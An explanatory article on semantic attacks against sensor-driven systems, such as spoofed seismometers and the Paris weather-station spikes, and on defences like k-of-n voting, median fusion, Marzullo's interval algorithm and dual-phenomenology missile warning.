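# Redundant sensors and shared human and machine decisions as a defence against semantic attack

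## What is a semantic attack on a system that relies on sensors?

A semantic attack leaves a computer system running normally but leads it to false conclusions about the world. The standard example is a nuclear power plant whose control system monitors the ground for earthquakes. An attacker fools the seismic sensors, and the plant shuts down for an earthquake that never happened, even though its sensors, software and shutdown procedure all work as designed.

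The example comes from *What Is Information Warfare?* (Libicki, 1995), an essay for the US National Defense University that divided information warfare into seven forms. Libicki separated semantic attack from hacker warfare by its outcome. Hacker warfare stops the victim's systems from working, whereas a system under semantic attack keeps working and its users believe that it works correctly, but it "will generate answers at variance with reality". The users' belief is part of the definition, so the attack has failed if they notice something wrong.

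In the essay's only sentence on defence, Libicki suggests that safeguards might lie in sensors "redundant by type and distribution", together with a wise division of decisions between humans and machines. Redundancy by type means observing the same event through sensors that work on different physical principles. Redundancy by location, which Libicki calls "distribution", means observing it from different places. Dividing decisions means dividing decision authority, the power to start, approve, veto or stop an action.

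Libicki mentions digital signatures to repel spoofing (making a sensor or receiver report a plausible but false value) and human oversight to weed out data that a computer accepts but a person would reject. The same page also gives a reason to doubt human oversight, since fraud on a network can happen too fast for the people who are supposed to catch it.

Libicki did not consider the threat urgent. He classed semantic attack under "cyberwarfare", the most speculative of the seven forms, and compared the whole discussion to Victorians debating air-to-air combat. Few systems in 1995 drew conclusions from outside data without a person in between, and Libicki expected designers to have developed safeguards by the time such systems became common. The essay's closing table lists the effectiveness of semantic attack as "Too soon to tell".

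### How the meaning of the term split

In *The history of the semantic hacking project*, Thompson and Guillory trace the term "semantic attack" to a 1994 paper by Libicki. Libicki divided attacks on computer networks into physical attacks on hardware, syntactic attacks on the way systems function (such as viruses and worms), and semantic attacks, which manipulate decisions.

In 2000, the security specialist Bruce Schneier borrowed the three levels but made people the target of semantic attacks. He wrote in *The Third Wave of Network Attacks* that such attacks "target the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content". His main example is a forged press release about the company Emulex, which cut its share price by 61 percent before anyone exposed the hoax. Schneier also observed that the investors who lost most had preprogrammed orders to sell, and he asked whether false inputs could fool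 the computers that control industrial processes. A person who hears something odd looks for corroboration almost by instinct, but a computer has only the inputs its designers provided and often no way to work out what corroboration would look like.

A group at Dartmouth College then studied both kinds of victim in its Semantic Hacking Project, which ran from 2001 to 2003. *Cognitive Hacking* (Cybenko, Giani and Thompson, 2003) distinguishes autonomous attacks, which run entirely inside computers and networks, from cognitive attacks, which succeed only if people change what they do. *Semantic Hacking and Intelligence and Security Informatics* (Thompson, 2003) uses "semantic" for attacks that mislead software agents and "cognitive" for attacks on the user's mind. Even within the group, the terms were not used consistently. Thompson and Guillory's later history applies "semantic" to attacks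 on the decisions of people, software and organisations.

In work on industrial control systems, a project that the US National Science Foundation funded from 2013 defined semantic attacks as malicious actions that drive a process into an unsafe state while the network traffic looks normal. *Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems* applies the term to false but valid-looking data passed between industrial controllers and the operator's screen, so that the operator acts on a false picture of the process.

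From here on, "semantic attack" has Libicki's meaning, but applies only to systems that sense the physical world. In such an attack, the system accepts false readings as valid, and its conclusion or action doesn't match reality. This includes cases where an operator trusts a falsified display, because the operator is part of how the system reaches its decision, but not cases where investors believe a forged press release.

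### From the event to the action

A chain of steps connects an earthquake to a reactor shutdown. The event is the movement of the ground. Part of a seismic sensor moves with it and turns the motion into a small voltage. Circuits amplify that voltage, filter out noise and convert the rest into numbers, and a cable or radio link carries this signal to a computer. In the interpretation step, software compares the numbers with a threshold and classifies the motion as an earthquake. The decision to shut down comes from a fixed rule or a human operator, and the action follows as control rods enter the core.

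Each step works only on the previous step's output. The software receives only numbers that normally accompany an earthquake, so false data that enters early can pass through every later step intact, even when all of them work perfectly. It can enter at the scene, in the sensing hardware or on the data link.

In April 2026 the French weather service, Météo-France, filed a police complaint alleging tampering with its station at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. On the evening of April 15 the temperature there had peaked at 18.8°C and begun to fall when the reading jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. Humidity dropped sharply at around the same time. A similar temperature spike had occurred on April 6. The betting platform Polymarket used the station's daily maximum to settle bets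 on the temperature in Paris, and *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports winning bets of $14,000 on April 6 and $20,000 on April 15. Nobody had confirmed the cause when these reports appeared. A meteorologist cited in *Polymarket* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, thought a heating device near the sensor was the most likely cause, and no neighbouring station recorded a matching change.

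If that explanation is right, the thermometer correctly measured the air around it, which was at about 22°C. The error came later, when the platform's rule treated that reading as the air temperature for Paris. *On Sensor Security in the Era of IoT and CPS*, by Panoff, Dutta and colleagues, had used nearly the same case as a simple teaching example. In it, someone heats the air near the thermometer of an automated home, and the reading for the whole home is wrong. A more accurate thermometer would not help, because the attack changes the temperature of the air that the thermometer is meant to measure.

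The case is also relevant to Libicki's forecast that safeguards would come before the systems that needed them. Roughly $1.4 million in bets depended on one thermometer. Members of a French climate association noticed the first spike the same evening, which supports the case for human oversight, but Polymarket still paid out. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reported that it did not reverse the payments. Polymarket switched to the station at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, but critics pointed out that this was again a single source.

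Sensors also respond to signals that their makers did not intend them to measure. A sensor measures acceleration or sound indirectly, by detecting a change in a small physical part, and more than one cause can produce the same change. In a typical accelerometer, that part is a tiny mass on springs. Acceleration shifts the mass, and a circuit turns the shift into a voltage. Sound near the mass's natural frequency also shifts it, and the voltage cannot be used to tell whether sound or acceleration was the cause.

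In *SoK*, a survey of such weaknesses, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call a response "out-of-range" when the stray signal is of the right physical kind but too strong or at the wrong frequency, as when a microphone for audible sound (20 hertz to 20 kilohertz) picks up ultrasound. They call it "cross-field" when the signal is of a different physical kind, as when sound moves an accelerometer or a microphone registers laser light as sound.

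The electronics behind the sensing part can make matters worse. An ideal amplifier multiplies its input *x* by a constant. A real one produces something closer to

*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + …

with small extra terms. Squaring a mixture of two frequencies creates, among other things, their difference, so two tones far above the sensor's working range can leave a low one inside it. Conversion to numbers adds another route, because the converter reads the voltage only at fixed intervals. At 1,000 readings a second, a vibration of 1,001 hertz gives the same numbers as a vibration of 1 hertz. Filters should remove such high frequencies before this step, but real filters weaken them without removing them entirely.

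Xiao and colleagues found that manufacturers seldom document these responses, because factory tests concentrate on accuracy with the intended signal. Designing all of them out is impractical. However, much of the evidence comes from laboratories, and attacks are much harder from a distance. The longest range the survey lists for attacks by sound or ultrasound on sensors other than microphones is 7.7 metres, and attacks by radio interference mostly need bulky, expensive equipment close to the target. A sensor deep inside a power plant, behind a fence and a thick wall, is therefore better protected than one on the outside of a car.

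Some attacks also exploit the interpretation step. Panoff and colleagues describe small changes to an image that make recognition software misclassify it. The camera has recorded the scene accurately, and the mistake occurs in the software.

In an attack on the **data link**, the scene is genuine and the sensor measures it correctly, but someone alters or replaces the readings on their way to the computer. Panoff and colleagues give a car's tyre-pressure network as an example. The falsified operator's screen in *Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems* is another, except that a person receives the false data.

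### What a digital signature can prove

Cryptography helps protect the data link. A sensor can use a secret key to digitally sign each message it sends. The receiver checks the signature with the matching public key, and a message that someone has forged or altered on the way fails the check. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key sent exactly these numbers.

A valid signature does not show that a reading is true. If the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle had signed its readings, the false reading of 21.9°C would have carried a valid signature. So would a false reading from an accelerometer that sound has set in motion, because the value is already false before it is signed. Libicki claims only that signatures ensure that a sensor's readings come from a sensor. Schneier warned against relying on "cryptographic magic wands" to stop semantic attacks.

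In *Cognitive Hacking and the Value of Information*, Cybenko, Giani and Thompson of the Dartmouth group proposed two checks to use alongside authentication when only one source is available. One scores the source's accuracy over repeated trials, and the other compares its new data with past records or a forecast. Weather data was one of their examples, and a large deviation would be a reason to hesitate before acting. But a good record offers no protection the first time someone tampers with the instrument. Comparison with past records catches only unusual values, and 22°C is not unusual for Paris in April. The temperature rose suspiciously, by five degrees in 12 minutes on a cooling evening, so a check on the rate of change would have stopped the reading, while a check on the daily maximum alone could easily have passed it.

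### Faults, false alarms and misses

In a semantic attack, the attacker chooses the value, the moment and the sensor. The faults engineers have long dealt with, such as drift, corroded wires and flat batteries, have no connection with what anyone stands to gain from them, and many are easy to spot because the value is absurd or stuck. The spikes in Paris, if someone caused them, were a semantic attack. They were small enough to be plausible but large enough to change which bets won, and they came late enough in the day that the natural maximum was already known.

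The usual calculation of reliability assumes that sensors fail independently. If two such sensors each give a false reading in one hour out of a thousand, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in a million hours. That figure does not apply to an attacker who can reach both sensors, because one person can then cause both errors at the same time. Voting among sensors may deal well with random faults, but against an attacker it has to meet a harder test, which is how many sensors one person can fool at once and what resources that takes.

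The resulting mistake can be a false alarm or a miss. A false alarm means acting on an event that did not happen, such as Libicki's earthquake or the one in the false earthquake alert of 2025. A miss means failing to act on an event that did happen. Panoff and colleagues describe both for the laser scanners of self-driving vehicles, where false light signals can make nonexistent objects appear or hide real ones. The same type of attack can therefore make a vehicle brake for nothing or drive into something.

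Designers cannot reduce both misses and false alarms by moving a threshold. Lowering the level of shaking at which a reactor shuts down reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Requiring several sensors to agree has a similar effect, because an attacker must then trigger more sensors to cause a false alarm but may need to block fewer to cause a miss. For a reactor, a false alarm is usually preferable to a miss, since an unnecessary shutdown interrupts the electricity supply while a missed earthquake could do far more harm. The choice is less clear for a car in fast traffic, where braking hard for a phantom obstacle is itself dangerous.

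## How can several sensors outvote a false reading?

Libicki's earthquake example has a real counterpart in the seismic trip systems of many reactor designs, which shut the reactor down automatically before strong shaking can significantly affect it. *Nuclear power plants* (2021), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets minimum requirements for these systems. The simplest protection against a false seismometer reading is to install several sensors that measure the same quantity and to act only when enough of them agree.

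### Voting against random faults

Under k-of-n voting, a system acts only when at least *k* of its *n* sensors report the event. For example, a plant might have several identical seismometer channels, each with its own sensor, wiring and electronics. In this example, each channel has a 0.01 chance of falsely reporting an earthquake during a fixed period without one, and a 0.02 chance of missing an earthquake when one occurs. The example assumes for now that the channels fail independently, although a shared cause such as a common power supply can make them fail together.

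With one channel, the plant's chance of a false alarm is 0.01 and its chance of a miss is 0.02. Under a 2-of-2 rule, a false shutdown requires both channels to be wrong at once, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, a hundredth of the single-channel figure. But the plant now responds to a real earthquake only if both channels detect it, which has a probability of 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. The chance of a miss therefore almost doubles, to 0.0396.

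A third channel improves on the single channel in both respects. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a false shutdown needs two or three false reports. There are three possible pairs of channels, so the probability is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298.

A miss also needs two or three silent channels:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.001184.

With four channels and a 2-of-4 rule, six pairs can cause a false shutdown, while a miss requires at least three silent channels:

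false alarm: 6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ = 0.000592

miss: 4 × 0.02³ × 0.98 + 0.02⁴ = 0.0000315.

Compared with 2-of-3, the fourth channel roughly doubles the false alarms and makes misses almost 38 times rarer. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a reactor, but false shutdowns do harm beyond the lost electricity. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that stopping and restarting puts stress on equipment, that start-up is itself hazardous, and that repeated false alarms make people lose confidence in the safety system.

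Their formulas also show how much the protection depends on timing. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a false signal on one channel does no harm unless a second channel fails before someone repairs the first. If each channel produces false signals at a rate λ, a repair takes an average time *T*, and the channels fail independently, the rate of false shutdowns is about 6λ²*T*. If each channel gives a false signal once in ten years and a repair takes a day, the plant would shut down falsely about once in 6,000 years. Quick repairs do not help against an attacker who falsifies two channels at once.

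### Voting against an attacker

To cause a false shutdown, an attacker must make *k* channels report an earthquake. To suppress a real shutdown, the attacker must leave no more than *k* − 1 channels working, and so must silence *n* − *k* + 1 of them. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1:

*k* + (*n* − *k* + 1) = *n* + 1.

| Rule | False alarm by chance | Miss by chance | Channels to falsify for a false shutdown | Channels to silence for a miss |
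|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| 2-of-2 | 0.0001 | 0.0396 | 2 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.000298 | 0.001184 | 2 | 2 |
| 2-of-4 | 0.000592 | 0.0000315 | 2 | 3 |
| 3-of-4 | 0.000004 | 0.002336 | 3 | 2 |

With a fixed number of channels, raising the threshold *k* by one forces an attacker to control one more channel to cause a false shutdown, but one fewer to block a necessary one. Making both attacks harder requires more channels. To prevent both failures when *f* channels are attacked, a plant needs at least 2*f* + 1 channels and a threshold of *f* + 1, which means three channels for one attacked channel and five for two.

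An attacker who controls one channel of a 2-of-3 system cannot decide the outcome alone, but a random fault in another channel can complete the attack. If the attacked channel permanently reports an earthquake, a single false signal from either of the other two shuts the plant down. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, about 67 times the chance with three sound channels and twice the chance with only one. If the attacker silences the channel instead, both of the others must detect an earthquake, and the chance of a miss rises to 0.0396. Until someone finds the bad channel, the plant is therefore worse off than it would be with one sound channel and no voting.

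The number of channels also doesn't show whether the operators would notice an attack. A dead channel is easier to spot than one that falsely but plausibly reports calm. Lundteigen and Rausand assume that a plant shuts down automatically once too many channels have visibly failed for the rest to produce *k* votes. This rule prevents a missed shutdown, but it gives an attacker another way to cause a false one. In a 3-of-4 system, an attacker would have to falsify three channels to imitate an earthquake, but could force the same shutdown by visibly disabling two.

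*Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) analyses how to choose the threshold when some sensors sending yes-or-no reports are under attack ("Byzantine" is the engineering term for a component that may send anything). The best threshold depends on the fraction of sensors under attack and on how often they reverse their reports. If attacked sensors always send the opposite of what they observe, the votes become useless when exactly half the sensors are under attack, because a "yes" is then equally likely with or without an event. The calculation assumes that the attacker's strategy is known when the votes are counted. An operator would rarely know it, so a threshold tuned to one expected attack could work poorly against another.

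### Mean and median

Many systems need a number, such as a speed or temperature, rather than a yes or no. Taking the mean of several readings reduces random error but doesn't protect against even one false sensor. *Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks* (Wagner, 2004) gives the example of a building that switches on its air conditioning when the average temperature passes a threshold. An occupant who wants a cooler office holds a cigarette lighter under one sensor. An attacker can shift the mean of *n* readings by an amount δ by changing one reading by *n*δ, and the formula doesn't limit how large that change can be. A yes-or-no vote avoids this weakness because each sensor can change the count by at most one.

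The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is much harder to move than the mean. If five thermometers read 19, 20, 20, 21 and 22 degrees, their mean is 20.4 and their median is 20. If a lighter raises the highest reading to 322, the mean jumps to 80.4 but the median stays at 20. If the lighter heats the coolest sensor instead, the median rises only to 21. As long as fewer than half the readings are false, at least one genuine reading lies at or below the median and at least one at or above it, so the median's error cannot exceed the largest error among the genuine readings.

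This robustness makes the result somewhat less accurate when nobody is attacking. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a study of AI monitors in finance, puts the variance of the median at π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the mean when there are many sensors and their errors follow a normal distribution. The same statistics apply to thermometers. A system that uses the median therefore needs about 57 percent more sensors to be as accurate as one that uses the mean. A trimmed mean is a compromise that discards a fixed fraction of the readings at each end and averages the rest. Trimming a quarter at each end protects against false readings as long as they make up less than a quarter of the total.

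Discarding extreme values is simple when one computer receives every reading, but harder when sensors reach a shared average by exchanging messages with their neighbours. In a simulation in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), false readings caused such a network to detect an event that had not happened. The paper proposes that each node drop its own measurement if it falls outside a set range, and then only receive messages from its neighbours. This can work when an attacker has fooled the sensor, but not when the attacker also controls the node's software and can ignore the rule.

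No method of combining readings can reliably identify the true value when half or more of the sensors are under attack, unless it has another source of information. Yang and Lv (2021) proved this in *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* for sensors that measure the distance to the car in front. If two of four sensors report 10 metres and the other two report 30, the readings are equally consistent with either pair being false. If fewer than half the sensors are under attack, only one explanation fits the readings, apart from measurement noise.

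Yang and Lv also proposed a way to estimate the true value when at most *q* of *N* sensors are false. Their algorithm averages the readings in every possible group of *N* − *q* sensors and measures how far each group's most distant member lies from that average. It then uses the average of the group for which this distance is smallest. Whatever the attacker sends, the error is at most three times the noise limit, which is the largest noise in an honest sensor. At least one group consists only of honest sensors, and all its members lie within twice the noise limit of their average. The chosen group's members lie at least as close to theirs. Since the chosen group always contains an honest sensor, its average is within twice the noise limit of that sensor's reading, which is itself within one noise limit of the truth.

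For a single distance, the plain median guarantees an error no larger than the noise, while the group method guarantees only that the error is within three times the noise. However, the group method averages several sensors, which can reduce ordinary noise. Both methods work even if the attacker switches sensors from one moment to the next.

### Marzullo's interval algorithm

A median treats all sensors alike, although some are much more precise than others. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) represents each reading as an interval that should contain the true value. A thermometer accurate to half a degree that reads 20 gives the interval [19.5, 20.5]. If the reading is ten seconds old and the temperature can change by at most 0.1 degrees a second, the interval grows by one degree on each side. A sensor counts as correct if its interval contains the true value.

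The algorithm then combines *n* intervals as follows:

1. Choose *f*, the largest number of sensors that might be false.
2. Go through all the interval endpoints in order, from lowest to highest, and keep count of how many intervals contain each point.
3. Find the lowest and the highest points that lie in at least *n* − *f* intervals. These are the ends of the fused interval.
4. Mark as false any sensor whose interval does not touch the fused interval.

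If no more than *f* of the *n* sensors are false, the intervals of at least *n* − *f* sensors contain the true value, so the fused interval must contain it too. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, checked this result with the computer proof system PVS.

The maximum width of the fused interval depends on *f*. If *f* is less than a third of the sensors, the fused interval is never wider than the interval of some correct sensor. If *f* is at least a third but less than half, the fused interval is never wider than some sensor's interval, but that sensor may be a false one. If *f* is half or more, the width has no limit. The middle case is dangerous mainly when a false sensor can report an interval of any width, and Marzullo showed that tolerating one false sensor then requires four sensors. If the system knows each sensor's width from its specification,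 it can identify a false sensor by its inflated interval, and three sensors are enough.

Take five sensors that measure a vehicle's speed. Four honest ones give [98, 102], [99, 103], [97, 101] and [100, 104]. The fifth is false and gives [102.5, 106]. Counting the intervals that cover each range of speeds gives:

| Speed | Intervals that contain it |
|---|---|
| 97 to 98 | 1 |
| 98 to 99 | 2 |
| 99 to 100 | 3 |
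| 100 to 101 | 4 |
| 101 to 102 | 3 |
| 102 to 102.5 | 2 |
| 102.5 to 103 | 3 |
| 103 to 104 | 2 |
| 104 to 106 | 1 |

With *f* = 1, a speed must lie in at least four intervals. Only speeds in [100, 101] qualify, and the false interval starts at 102.5, so the algorithm detects it. With *f* = 2, three intervals are enough. The lowest qualifying speed is 99 and the highest is 103, so the fused interval is [99, 103], four times as wide as before. The false reading goes undetected because it overlaps the top end. With *f* = 3, which is more than half the sensors, the fused interval is [98, 104], wider than any of the original readings.

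Setting *f* too high lets false readings pass, but setting it too low can make the algorithm mark an honest sensor as false. Suppose the attacker also controls the sensor that gave [100, 104], and that the two false sensors now give [101.5, 105] and [101.5, 105.5]. The three honest sensors place the speed between 99 and 101. With *f* = 1, however, only speeds from 101.5 to 102 lie in four intervals. The fused interval therefore excludes the true speed, and the algorithm marks the honest sensor that gave [97, 101] as false. Designers can't determine *f* from the sensors' accuracy, so they have to judge how many sensors one attacker could reach.

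Even with the right *f*, the algorithm cannot always identify the false sensor. If three sensors give intervals *a*, *b* and *c*, and *b* overlaps both of the others but *a* and *c* do not overlap, then either *a* or *c* must be false, but the data do not show which. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023), which extends the interval approach to systems that change over time, includes a case where two of three sensors are false. The attacker shifts their readings by nearly the same amount, 10.03 and 10. The method produces two separate intervals and cannot choose between them, while a simple majority vote would have chosen the false pair.

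Another weakness is that a small change in one reading can make the fused interval jump. In the example with *f* = 2, moving the false interval's lower end from 103 to 103.1 lowers the top of the fused interval from 103 to 102. Rushby generally preferred a variant by Schmid and Schossmaier because small changes in the readings produce only small changes in its output.

With an interval, designers must also decide what counts as dangerous. Marzullo's example is a pressure vessel with a relief valve. To prevent an explosion, the valve should open if any pressure in the interval is above the limit, even though it will sometimes open unnecessarily. An action that is safe only above a certain pressure, such as injecting a catalyst, should wait until every value in the interval is above that minimum. If the vehicle in the speed example must stay below 102.5, the wide interval [99, 103] triggers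 an alarm even though the true speed is no more than 101. As long as *f* is large enough, such a cautious rule never misses a real danger, but an attacker can still cause false alarms.

### Attackers who see the other readings first

Ivanov, Pajic and Lee (2016), in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied this kind of attacker. In many vehicles, sensors take turns sending readings over a shared cable, and every device on the cable can read them. A compromised sensor near the end of the queue can therefore see the earlier readings before sending its own. In their model, the attacker knows the fusion algorithm and controls fewer than half the sensors. It tries to make the fused interval as wide as possible while keeping the compromised sensors' intervals overlapping it, so that the check for false sensors does not detect them.

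The fused interval is provably never wider than the two widest correct intervals put together. The worst case depends heavily on which sensors the attacker controls. Taking over the least precise sensors makes it no worse than it would be without an attack, since those sensors give wide intervals even when they work correctly. Taking over the most precise ones can produce the worst case possible for that number of attacked sensors. A precise sensor normally narrows the result, but an attacker can place its false interval at one edge of a wide correct interval while the true value lies at the other. Designers with a limited budget should therefore protect their most precise sensors first.

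Fusion methods that give precise sensors more weight can let one sensor dominate the combined estimate. Suppose three sensors have typical errors of 0.2, 1 and 2, and the system weights each by one over the square of its error, a standard choice. The first sensor then receives about 95 percent of the total weight. Xiao and colleagues describe attacks on such a dominant sensor, in which spoofing it alone was enough to mislead the combined estimate.

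The order in which sensors transmit can also limit the damage. Ivanov and colleagues recommend an ascending schedule, in which the most precise sensors send first. An attacker who controls a precise sensor must send its reading before seeing most of the others, while one who controls an imprecise sensor sees more readings but can do less with that information. For three sensors with intervals 5, 11 and 17 units wide, one of them under attack, the fused interval averaged 10.77 units under this schedule and 13.58 under the reverse order. With five sensors, four of width 5 and one of width 20, and two under attack, the averages were 6.71 and 10.32. The ascending order was never worse on average in any combination they tried, but they did not prove that this holds in general, and the reverse order did better for some individual sets of readings.

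They then simulated three LandSharks, unmanned ground robots, driving in a line at 10 miles per hour. Each robot had two wheel encoders with intervals 0.2 mph wide, a GPS receiver (1 mph) and a camera (2 mph). An alarm went off if the fused interval reached 9.5 or 10.5 mph. Every alarm that the attack caused was false:

| Order of transmission | Too fast, current readings only | Too slow, current readings only | Too fast, with past readings | Too slow, with past readings |
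|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most precise first | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Least precise first | 15.29% | 16.8% | 2.98% | 2.63% |
| Random | 5.22% | 5.61% | 4.9% | 4.8% |

Past readings help because a vehicle's speed can change only so much between two readings. The system can widen a sensor's previous interval by the largest possible change and keep only the part that overlaps the same sensor's new interval. The tested version assumes that an uncompromised sensor stays uncompromised throughout. An attacker who moves from sensor to sensor breaks that assumption, and the system then has to use a less precise method.

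In an experiment on a real LandShark, researchers drove the robot in a straight line using the GPS receiver and the two encoders, and falsified the right encoder, which sent its reading second. Against the stronger of two attacks, the fused interval had an average width of 0.652 metres per second with the least precise sensors first and 0.399 with the most precise first, a reduction of 39 percent. Against a cruder attack that added a constant offset, the widths were 0.483 and 0.395. The experiment tested only one robot with one attacked sensor on a straight course, so the percentages may not carry over to other vehicles, but reordering the sensors requires no new ones.

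### Newer fusion methods

Marzullo's algorithm returns a range, and taking its midpoint as the estimate ignores how many sensors support each part of the range. The later Brooks–Iyengar algorithm (1996) gives more weight to the parts where more sensors' intervals overlap. Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar (2022) generalised this approach in *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks*. Their method takes every group of sensors that could be the correct ones, finds the range where the group's intervals overlap, and averages the midpoints of these ranges. In the version they tested, a group gets more weight if its intervals overlap widely and each of its sensors is precise.

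This formula gives about 100.7 for the five speed readings above, assuming two sensors are false, while the midpoint of Marzullo's interval is 101. The four correct readings overlap from 100 to 101, so the newer estimate falls inside that range and the older one falls on its edge. The false reading still has some influence because it overlaps two correct readings between 102.5 and 103, but this overlap is narrow and receives little weight.

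Temprana Alonso and colleagues proved that their formula has the smallest possible average squared error under the assumptions of their simulation, which used ten sensors, one to seven of them faulty. The older Marzullo and Brooks–Iyengar algorithms also did well in the simulation when no more than about a third of the sensors were faulty. The team also proved that accuracy conflicts with agreement when several computers each make their own estimate and a faulty sensor sends them different readings. In the extreme case, computers can agree perfectly by ignoring the sensors and all outputting the same fixed number.

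The method is "optimal" in the sense that it has the lowest average error when faulty sensors send random values unrelated to the true one. The researchers say that these sensors can represent an attacker, but the attacker in the LandShark experiment chose false values to fit the readings from the uncompromised sensors. The method may not be the best against that kind of attacker, and the simulation did not include one.

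Research on Marzullo's approach has also tested more sensors and ways to keep their readings private. *CRSF* (2026) runs five algorithms of this type, with between 3 and 261 simulated sensors, inside a cryptographic protocol designed to combine readings without revealing them. If such a protocol also hid each sensor's reading from the other sensors, an attacker would lose the advantage of sending last. But in the tests with faulty sensors, those sensors sent nothing, which is much easier to handle than a plausible false value.

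## What do sensors of different types add?

Voting, medians and interval fusion all fail once an attacker controls enough of the sensors, and if the sensors are identical, one method may fool them all. Using different types of sensors makes this harder, because a trick that works on one physical principle seldom works on another. Sound can shake the mass inside an accelerometer, but it does not change the radio signals that a GPS receiver measures, and a false GPS signal does not move the mass. To fool both, an attacker needs a loudspeaker and a radio transmitter and has to know how each sensor responds. The two false readings must also correspond to the same motion at the same moment, or comparing them will expose the attack.

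Even small differences in design can help. Xiao and colleagues note that different models of motion sensor usually resonate at different frequencies, so a single tone rarely disturbs them all. They suggest building several sensing elements with different resonances into one accelerometer, which would cost less than adding whole sensors.

They also describe two exceptions. Electrical interference that enters through the wiring can spread to all the redundant sensors at once. A fusion rule that lets one sensor dominate can also cancel the benefit of using different types, as happened in systems that work out a vehicle's tilt from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer.

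A third exception is an attack that changes the scene the sensors measure. If someone did heat the air around the Paris weather station, a second thermometer based on another principle would have shown the same rise. The drop in humidity there would also have seemed to confirm the rise, since relative humidity falls when air warms. Using different types of sensor protects best when the attacker imitates an event's effect on one sensor without producing the event's other effects.

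### Infrared and radar in missile warning

The United States has long used this principle to detect nuclear attack. Satellites can detect the infrared radiation of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground-based radars then track the missile as a solid object. The military calls this "dual phenomenology". *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), described it as a critical design feature that had been in place for many years.

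Each type also makes up for a weakness in the other. The Space Review describes a debate in the 1960s over whether warning satellites were worth their cost when the country already had radars. One argument for satellites was that radar might give only five minutes' warning of a Soviet weapon that would travel partway around the Earth in orbit. Satellites could give an earlier warning, but they were easier to confuse.

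Other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a rocket motor in infrared. According to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they produced many harmless detections. In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 to evaluate possible threats. A second type of sensor lets operators keep the first one sensitive without treating each detection as an attack.

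Harmless objects can also cause false alarms on radar. In October 1979 a radar on the US west coast generated a false report of a launch and impact after detecting an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. The rocket body had no burning motor for a satellite to detect. Natural causes of error therefore rarely affect both types of sensor at once. To fool both, an attacker would have to produce a convincing heat source at a plausible launch site and then, minutes later, matching echoes at distant radars.

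The sensors are largely independent, but the handling of their data is less so. In 1980 the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to four command posts. Data from all other sensors went first to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, which analysed them and passed the results to the other three posts. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began in computers and communications equipment rather than in the sensors, while the Soviet one of 1983 came from a satellite system (UPI, 2019).

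*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) gives a more recent description, based on a partly censored US military instruction from 2011. The instruction defines warning coverage as the ability to detect long-range missiles with both infrared and radar. It grades each sensor type by how much of the threat area it covers: green for at least 75 percent, yellow for 25 to 74.9 percent and red for less. Its listed radars include sites in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain. But one control station in Colorado processes the satellite data both for nuclear warning and for warning of shorter-range missiles abroad. Hayes points out that a fault or cyberattack there could affect both kinds of warning.

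Confirmation also takes time. An intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes, and the radars may pick it up several minutes after the satellites do. Missiles fired from submarines can arrive sooner. For short-range missiles fired at forces abroad, the 2011 instruction prioritizes speed and allows more false reports.

Requiring both types also makes it easier to block a true warning, as with the 2-of-2 rule for seismometers. An attacker who blinds the satellites can't fake a confirmed attack but may delay the confirmation of a real one. Military Times' *Space warfare in 2026* (2026) lists jamming, cyberattacks and dazzling sensors with directed energy as threats to US military satellites, and US officials say that such reversible attacks happen daily or almost daily. In the American system in 1980, the NORAD commander weighed all the available data rather than applying a mechanical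 vote. This allowed the commander to act on strong evidence from one type of sensor, but it also made the protection depend on that person's judgement.

The two-source rule still appears to be in force. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom state in the present tense that two different sources must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States retaliates. The public evidence for the details is older, and Hayes warns that newer orders may have replaced the 2011 instruction.

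The infrared half is changing quickly. In October, Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force had retired the last two satellites of a series dating from the 1970s. A newer generation remains in service, and the Space Force is adding many small satellites in low orbit. According to The Straits Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*, an internal report from January 2026 warned of a high probability that serious defects would be found only after launch. More satellites would make the infrared half harder to blind, but they would not add a third physical principle.

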